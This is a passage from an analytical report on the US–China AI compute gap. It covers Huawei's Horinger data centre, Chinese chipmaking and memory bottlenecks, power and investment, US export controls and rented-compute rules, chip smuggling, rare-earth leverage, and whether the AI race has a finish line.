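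| Largest site | Colossus 2: 1.1 million H100e | Horinger or a similar site: 81,000 H100e (36,000 to 141,000) |
| One developer | OpenAI: 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, at most about 2.2 million H100e | DeepSeek: Huawei chips worth about 10,000 H100e, plus its Nvidia chips |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or as much as 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges. This is a comparison of companies rather than factories, since TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. It excludes other designers, such as Google in the United States and Cambricon in China.

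The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to installed chips equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, ServerNews reported. Chinese companies rent about a million of those abroad, which leaves 3.6 million in China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives a much lower official Chinese count of 788 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. That count is older and presumably omits smuggled chips, though this may not explain the whole difference.

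The American figure is the least reliable in the table. Tao cites an earlier Epoch estimate that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. Applying that ratio to China's 3.6 million gives about 17 million for the United States. The true number could well be higher, because Nvidia will ship more than that this year alone.

OpenAI disclosed its capacity for 2023 and 2024 in gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts its capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 GW. Converting this to 2.2 million H100e assumes that all of OpenAI's chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, but many were older. The DeepSeek figure comes from a leaked transcript of remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined the transcript, in which Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had 16,000 Huawei chips,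 equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips.

Estimates of the American lead vary so much largely because they measure different things. American data centres have 56 GW of capacity and Chinese ones 24 GW, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). That is a lead of only 2.3 to one, but data centres also house ordinary servers, and Chinese AI chips do less work per watt. IFP's estimate of 16 to one covers only the compute used for training. Chinese companies may have less left for training because they must serve their customers from a smaller stock of chips.

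### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the three largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the campus's computing power, mainly from satellite images.

Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. The type, size and number of cooling units on a building show roughly how much heat it can remove, and therefore how much power its servers can draw. They left out the buildings in the campus's north zone, which had too few units for modern AI servers. Four other buildings had enough cooling to support 286 MW in total. The local substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, which broadly supports that estimate, according to Xataka's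 *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or coloured blurs from moving fans. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

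SpaceX's AI division owns the world's largest AI data centre by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1.112 million H100e, so Horinger has about 7% of its computing power. Two other Chinese sites, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 104,000 H100e this month, when its fourth building opens, and 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 2 should reach 1.8 million H100e early next year. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and every record-holder has been American.

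### A 30-day training run

A training run requires a fixed number of operations, so it takes longer at a smaller site. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, so a run that takes 30 days on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger if both sites used their chips equally well. The estimate for Horinger has a wide interval, so the run could take anywhere from eight months to two and a half years.

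The difference matters much less for smaller models. The hypothetical pretraining run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations described earlier would take about seven and a half hours on Colossus 2 and just over four days at Horinger, assuming the same sustained speed per H100 as before. However, Colossus 2 could complete nearly 100 such runs in a month.

Real runs would differ from this calculation, partly because developers rarely have a whole site to themselves. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division all use Colossus 2, and Horinger probably also serves many customers.

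The two sites are also unlikely to use their chips equally well. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another, and better software reduces the wait. If Colossus 2 achieved 40% of its peak speed and Horinger 30%, the 412 days would become about 550. But a run on more chips loses more time to communication and breakdowns, which would favour the smaller site.

The gap is narrower for work that depends on memory speed, such as generating text during reinforcement learning. The Ascend 910C can read 3.2 terabytes a second from memory and the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 can read 8. By that measure Horinger has about 10% of Colossus 2's capacity rather than 7%.

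Few developers would wait 430 days, because competitors would release several better models in the meantime. A company with only Horinger would train a smaller model or look for more chips elsewhere.

### How Huawei's chips get made

Huawei designs the Ascend 950, its current AI chip, around the limits of Chinese manufacturing. The earlier 910C had two large pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. The 950 has two of about 400. Smaller dies are more likely to be free of defects. A simple model puts the share of good dies at:

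e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a hypothetical but plausible rate, 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei would therefore get about 70% more usable silicon from the same wafer with the smaller dies, but each chip would contain less of it.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes the dies. Chipmakers use light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet machines, which export controls keep out of China, so SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. This takes longer and creates more chances for errors in each layer. SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest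 chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a think-tank estimate that SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, was 26% in September, compared with 90% at TSMC.

Most advanced AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor dies and connect to them through thousands of tiny wires. China's main producer, CXMT, has only begun to make HBM in volume. Huawei has responded by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for processing a user's input, which mostly requires arithmetic. The 950DT uses HBM and is better at generating the answer, which requires repeatedly fetching the model's parameters.

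Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck this year. The table shows Epoch's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 and where the memory comes from.

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
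| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM, and Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year. The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Epoch, but the split between memory sources is much less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reported that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, confirmed the shortage and said the company can't meet demand even in China.

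More Chinese HBM would help Huawei, but not by enough to close the compute gap with Nvidia this decade. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM this year as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. That makes a compute gap of almost 200 to one, not counting Huawei's stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory. By 2028, the HBM gap should fall to 11 to one, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should rise to nine to one, leaving a compute gap of about 100 to one.

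In Epoch's most optimistic case for China, Huawei produces chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's output this year, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Huawei could exceed this forecast if it found new ways to use slower memory, as it did with the 950PR.

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack, and Huawei is due to release a version with 8,192 this quarter. At that size, data has to pass through shared connections that can become congested. The system may therefore work well for models that need little communication between distant chips and badly for others. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to check this.

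Finally, developers need software that turns a model into instructions for the chips. Nvidia's is called CUDA, and AI companies have spent years finding and reporting its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, but it could improve quickly now that the chip shortage gives China's best developers a reason to work on it.

### Running a model and training one

DeepSeek is Huawei's best-known customer. This month it said that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. It also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, TechNode reported in September. Those chips would provide as much computing power as about 80,000 H100s, which is what Horinger has today. But 160,000 is half of the 950DTs that Epoch estimates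 will be produced this year, so delivery could take a while.

DeepSeek had no plans to use those chips for training, which is harder than answering users. To answer users, a company can divide its chips into small groups that each hold a copy of the model and work independently. If one group fails, the others continue, and affected users can try again. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks and must repeatedly combine their results. One slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others, and small numerical errors can build up until the run fails.

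DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. It then went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch. Live traffic on the Ascend 950 shows that Huawei's chips and software are good enough for a demanding commercial service, but not that DeepSeek could have built the model handling that traffic without Nvidia.

Zhipu offers better evidence that Chinese chips can train a competitive model. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu, whose official documents describe training on Ascend chips, though at least 40% of top models come with no information on hardware. A claim that a model was trained on Ascend chips can also refer to a late stage of training that needs far less compute than pretraining.

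Zhipu has built a 1 GW data centre for training with only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on, Tom's Hardware reported. It is probably far from full, because at Horinger's 1.5 kW per chip, a gigawatt would supply more than 650,000 chips, or over 40% of Huawei's output this year. Zhipu's next few models should be a good test of how well large training runs work on Chinese hardware.

### Electricity

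China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan. It can build a large data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, Világgazdaság reported. China has about 50 GW of additional data centre capacity under construction or announced, roughly twice what it has now.

The clearest example is Ulanqab, a windy city in Inner Mongolia where 89 data centres are operating or planned. Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) toured the city's Galaxy campus in September and reported in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* that its builder, Envision, had completed the first 120 MW within a year at a fifth of American costs.

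Announcements about such sites need checking, though. When Galaxy opened in August, Envision said the site could support a million GPUs, according to Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026). A month later, Tan and colleagues found that most of the campus was still under construction. If a million GPUs shared 120 MW, each would get 120 watts, whereas Colossus 2 needs about 2,150 watts per chip. At best, a million is the number of GPUs the finished campus would have space for.

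Cheap electricity saves little compared with the cost of chips. Industrial users pay about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Ulanqab and 0.80 in Beijing. At a site as large as Colossus 2, that difference would save roughly $540 million a year, but the site cost an estimated $35.8 billion to build. Abundant power helps companies mainly by letting them use new chips as soon as they have them.

American companies, by contrast, often lack enough electricity. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 49 GW short of power by 2028, Heffernan reported. SpaceX installed its own gas turbines to get Colossus 2 running quickly, but other developers may have to wait until as late as 2030 for turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. Local opposition adds to the delays.

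China's extra power partly makes up for its less efficient chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt and Colossus 2 gets about 1,180, so a Chinese site with the same power has about 40% of the compute. To match Colossus 2 with Ascend 910Cs, Huawei would need 2.3 GW, which China could supply, and nearly 1.5 million chips, which is over half a million more 910Cs than Huawei had sold by the end of March.

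All the AI chips Huawei makes in 2025 and 2026 would need only about 3.5 GW of power, and China has 24 GW of data centres. Another power station would therefore add little to China's AI compute this year, but could add a lot to America's. Heffernan argues that energy will decide the contest. That could prove true in the 2030s, if China learns to make enough chips while American projects wait for power.

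### Investment

Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle will invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, according to Goldman Sachs projections cited by Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. These totals include some spending abroad and on things other than AI, but leave out state projects. China's planning agency intends to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in a national computing network between 2026 and 2030, according to Raymond (2026), in *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*. Even if all of that came on top of the companies' spending, it would add only about $59 billion a year.

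A given sum seems to buy less compute in China than in the United States, despite China's low building costs. Epoch estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e, while Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100e. The savings on buildings don't make up for chips that are expensive for the computing power they provide. The comparison uses the older 910C, so the Ascend 950 may narrow the difference.

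American spending may be harder to sustain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that spending on AI computing reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. The five big companies' investment was also on course to exceed their operating cash in the third quarter, which leaves them more dependent on borrowing. A sharp fall in lending could slow American construction, though existing data centres would keep running.

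### Can better algorithms make up the difference?

Better algorithms can substitute for more chips. If a new training method halves the number of operations needed for a given capability, each chip can do the work of two. With a sixteenth of America's training compute, China would need methods 16 times as efficient as America's to make up the whole difference.

But efficiency gains narrow the gap only if one country has them and the other doesn't. If both adopt a method that halves the compute needed for training, both can do twice as much training and the ratio is still 16 to one. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and American developers can use them on far more chips. Finding new methods also takes many experiments, which need compute.

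Even so, Chinese models are closer to the frontier than the chip gap alone would suggest. IFP calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months on the ECI, according to Heffernan. Under Epoch's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, the lead would be about 19 months. IFP put the actual lead at 6.5 months.

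IFP attributes the difference mainly to distillation. That is plausible, but more efficient engineering would also shorten the lag, and nobody has measured the two separately. The 16-fold figure also compares whole countries. Several American companies train competing frontier models, so the best model uses only part of the national total. A Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one model can be closer to its American rivals than the totals imply.

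Efficiency helps less with serving customers, because cheaper and better models attract more use. Use of Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, nearly exhausted the company's computing capacity.

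## Access to chips: export licences, rented computing and smuggling

A company can train a model on rented chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies rent over a fifth of their computing power abroad. A rented chip is just as fast as one the company owns, but the company can lose access to it more easily. Alibaba can keep using a chip it owns in Hangzhou whatever the US government decides, but if it rents one in Malaysia, the owner can cancel the contract or may need American permission to continue.

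American officials focused the first export controls on who owned chips and did not issue a rule specifically on renting them until November 2026. By then they had changed their minds several times about which chips Chinese companies could buy.

### From the H100 to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. They cover advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment used to make the chips, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

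The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026) recounts that Nvidia created the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers because it could no longer freely sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The 2022 limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia got under it mainly by slowing that connection. Slowing the connection stopped helping a year later, when BIS replaced connection speed with performance density, which is processing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

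Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has only about 15% of the H100's processing speed but faster memory, so it is much better for answering users than for pretraining. The Trump administration banned it in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, when Chinese developers badly needed chips to serve customers. Moonshot had just admitted that its popular Kimi K2 was very slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

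In August, however, Beijing warned Chinese AI companies not to buy the H20, citing concerns about security and quality, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Nvidia told investors in its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders never came.

### The H200 licences

In December 2025, a few weeks after meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger concession, because the H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, more than six times that of the H20.

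Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS set in January. Exports must not reduce the supply for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Buyers have to follow screening procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive for testing. Chinese officials reportedly worried that chips passing through American territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

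Using licensing records, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. If all of them had arrived, they would have added about as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make this year.

Beijing was the main obstacle to Nvidia's H200 sales. Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms* reported that Chinese companies pulled back from their orders after official guidance, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators China's government wanted to keep investment focused on its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* reported that Trump discussed the chips with Xi in Beijing in May and said afterwards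 that China "chose not to" approve the purchases.

Beijing later relented a little. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries by August, but most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October.

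Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting cited by Financial Express. Those 600,000 can't all be part of the $2.4 billion, because that would mean a price of only $4,000 a chip. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned five days earlier over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after pressure from Trump. Sales have not resumed since his return, and the scandal has strengthened support in Congress for tighter controls.

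### How renting worked, and the November rule

Renting computing power boomed after October 2023, when BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It was unclear from the text whether the rule covered rented computing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

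In a typical arrangement, a cloud company buys Nvidia servers and installs them in a country such as Malaysia. A Chinese developer sends its data and code over the internet, trains a model there and downloads the finished weights, without the chips ever entering China.

The rule that BIS released on 16 November and that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips in any data centre abroad that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. It also applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries. Installed chips can also need a licence if their owner starts renting them to such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

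BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 16,000 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

A developer with 750 H100s has enough for experiments but not for a frontier model. The hypothetical pretraining run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 15 months on those chips. The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, so a developer can't get around the limit by joining several small sites, but could apparently still rent chips at separate sites for separate jobs. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI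 Chips Abroad* (2026).

Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report to the government every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exemption appears to cover only this requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would presumably still need permission to rent a large cluster to Alibaba.

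The new rule on remote access may be open to challenge in court. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it asked Congress for authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts this with the new rule, which BIS issued without waiting for Congress to grant that authority. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already banned this kind of renting.

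### Early effects on Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but had not done so by 26 November. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The rule was only a week old at the time, so it can't explain much of the delay so far. Zhipu has done more than any other leading Chinese developer to train on Huawei chips, but the prediction suggests that it still relies on rented American chips for its largest models.

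Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on, mostly abroad. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. But the licence requirement for large clusters applies in Europe too.

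Slower releases would increase the measured American lead even if each new Chinese model were no further behind at release. If Moonshot were China's only frontier developer and released a model every six months, each 4.4 months behind at release like Kimi K3, the average lag would be 7.4 months. With a year between releases, it would be 10.4 months. Other Chinese developers will fill some of the gaps, so the real effect should be smaller.

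These forecasts come from anonymous sources and assume a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will judge each application separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Suppliers have reacted faster, with Nvidia telling manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, the Financial Times reported.

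### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smugglers buy servers in a country where sales are legal and send them to China. Banned chips worth $1 billion entered China over about three months in 2025, Mint reported. US intelligence director Jay Clayton has confirmed that China obtained top Nvidia chips despite the controls, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang After Trump Pressure Amid China Spy Concerns*.

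The largest alleged case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA establishes export control committee following Jensen Huang resignation*, The Information reported that the connection between Huang and the former Megaspeed executive may have helped at least $7.5 billion of chips reach China. That sum would pay for about 230,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's cost of $32,000 each, buildings included, which is nearly three times the computing power at Horinger.

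On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). But Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

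Researchers have also found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The US has never allowed Blackwell sales to China. But the patterns can't prove smuggling, because a model trained on Blackwell chips rented in Malaysia would presumably have them too.

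For the same reason, tracking chips solves only part of the problem. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use software that reports where its chips are. The software could reveal that a server had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but not that a Chinese customer was using one still in Singapore.

### Do export controls work?

The argument for controls assumes that computing power limits what AI developers can achieve, that controls reduce the computing power available to China, and that Chinese chips won't soon make up the difference.

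The evidence for the first assumption is good, but the effect may be modest. The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute is worth 13 months, or about three months per doubling. Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress implies nearly five months per doubling. Losing all the chips they rent abroad would cut Chinese companies' total computing power by about 22%, which by these estimates would set them back only five to seven weeks. Moonshot expects a much longer delay, probably because it depends on rented chips far more than the average company. The national figure also treats all chips as interchangeable, although large clusters of Nvidia chips are especially valuable for pretraining.

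Controls have clearly reduced China's supply of chips, though smuggling and renting have made up some of the loss. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's advanced chip market, and Huang says its share has fallen to effectively zero. The 880,000 chips approved by May would have increased China's installed computing power by about a quarter, far more than the known smuggling cases. But Beijing kept most of those chips out, so American policy isn't responsible for all of this year's shortage.

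The third assumption looks sound for the next few years, because Huawei's output is low and DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 will be a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

Huang's main argument against a ban is that it gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and a stronger reason to improve, while sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January that sales would boost China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

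Recent events count against Huang's view in the short term. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand won't quickly produce more chips. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 and the H200 when Washington allowed them, which suggests it wants its own chip industry whether or not American chips are available.

Huang's objection is stronger in the long run. Developers such as Zhipu and DeepSeek would have less reason to help improve Huawei's software if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. Chan expects the American lead to widen at first, but China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The controls may therefore be most effective in the same years that they most encourage China to replace Nvidia's chips.

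Lost revenue is a weaker objection for now, because Nvidia is growing very quickly without relying on China's AI market. In August, it forecast $108 billion in revenue for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data centre chips to China. It took in $115.8 billion, about 2% of it from the licensed sales to China. Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion a year, which would be a serious loss if demand elsewhere weakened.

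### Rare earths and the truce

China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, robots and fighter jets. China refines 91% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of these magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). It also dominates the supply of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use.

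A shortage of magnets can do damage faster than a shortage of chips, because a car factory has to stop when its magnets run out, while an AI company that can't buy new chips still has its old ones. But each time China cuts off supply, it gives other countries a reason to build their own refineries, which weakens its leverage. Huang sees the same problem in Washington's chip controls. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up in rare earths within ten months, which seems very optimistic given China's share of refining.

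In October 2025, after months of rising tariffs, Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea. The United States reduced some tariffs, and China postponed new controls on rare earths and promised to buy American soybeans. The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027 (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). On 9 November, China formally extended its pause on the rare-earth controls (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026).

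The rule on renting tested the truce. Chinese officials had warned against further chip restrictions the week before the rule came out, and Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. But about a week after the rule came out, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Beijing may have decided that the rule wasn't worth a new trade war, or it may be holding back its strongest response until it sees how many licences BIS grants.

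### Could the presidents trade chips for minerals?

Chips came up at the Beijing summit in May. Afterwards, Trump said of the H200 that "something could happen", and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the next step was up to China. The presidents announced no exchange of chips for minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since talked of a "bigger deal" rather than "a series of smaller things", without saying that chips would be part of it.

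Several deadlines fall close together this winter.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce and China's pause on rare-earth controls expire |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the American rule close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies need licences |

Trump has little to gain by offering more H200s, because Beijing has kept out most of those he already approved. Blackwell chips would be worth much more to China, but he has repeatedly opposed selling them.

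Congress may soon take that choice away. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and includes provisions against remote access. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced chips. None had become law by 4 December.

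Selling chips for minerals would also be risky for Washington, because China could stop exporting rare earths at any time but the United States couldn't take back the chips. Rented computing is easier to trade because the United States can withdraw a licence or let it expire if China breaks the deal, although Chinese companies would keep any models they had already trained. BIS can grant such licences case by case without announcing a change of policy. If the presidents do trade access to chips, a deal that exchanges more generous licensing of rented computing for a longer pause on mineral controls is therefore more plausible than a sale of Blackwells, unless Congress rules out such licensing first.

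## What a lead could be used for

In September, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). Both remarks imply that there is a point after which the country behind can no longer catch up.

Others who care about the American lead don't believe in a finish line, or don't rely on one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain power by spreading a technology through their economies, regardless of who builds the best version first. Anthropic's Dario Amodei values a lead largely because the country in front can slow down to make its models safer without falling behind. A seven-month lead could therefore be decisive if there is a finish line,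 nearly worthless if Ding is right, or, on Amodei's view, worth about seven months of safety work.

### Is there a finish line?

Nobody has said exactly what the United States and China are racing to achieve. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. An example would be a system for attacking weapons and infrastructure that the other side could neither detect nor counter.

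By that test, the case for a finish line is stronger for hacking than for drones. A model can attack a network as soon as it is good enough, but an army of AI-driven drones also needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, and China is strong in manufacturing. American models were far better than Kimi K3 at hacking in July, but AISI put the lag at only four to seven months. Defenders can use that time to patch the flaws a new model finds. An attack would end the race only if its damage lasted much longer than the lead.

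Believing that the AI race has a finish line can make an agreement harder to reach, even if there is no finish line. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. Countries may face the same problem. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a two-player race in which the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and how sure the players are that there is a prize.

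A simpler calculation shows why the size of the prize matters so much. Suppose a government thinks that racing while its rival pauses would give it a 90% chance of winning a prize worth W and a 10% chance of a catastrophe costing C. If pausing together is worth zero, the government should pause only if:

0.1 × C > 0.9 × W

Losing control of AI has to be more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Many people would think it easily is if winning means a few good years for exporters, but far fewer would if winning means permanent supremacy.

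A large lead could also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. This is speculation, and China responded mildly to tighter chip controls this autumn. But the warning follows from the finish-line view, because a government that expected to lose everything soon would have little reason to wait before acting.

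### If AI takes over AI research

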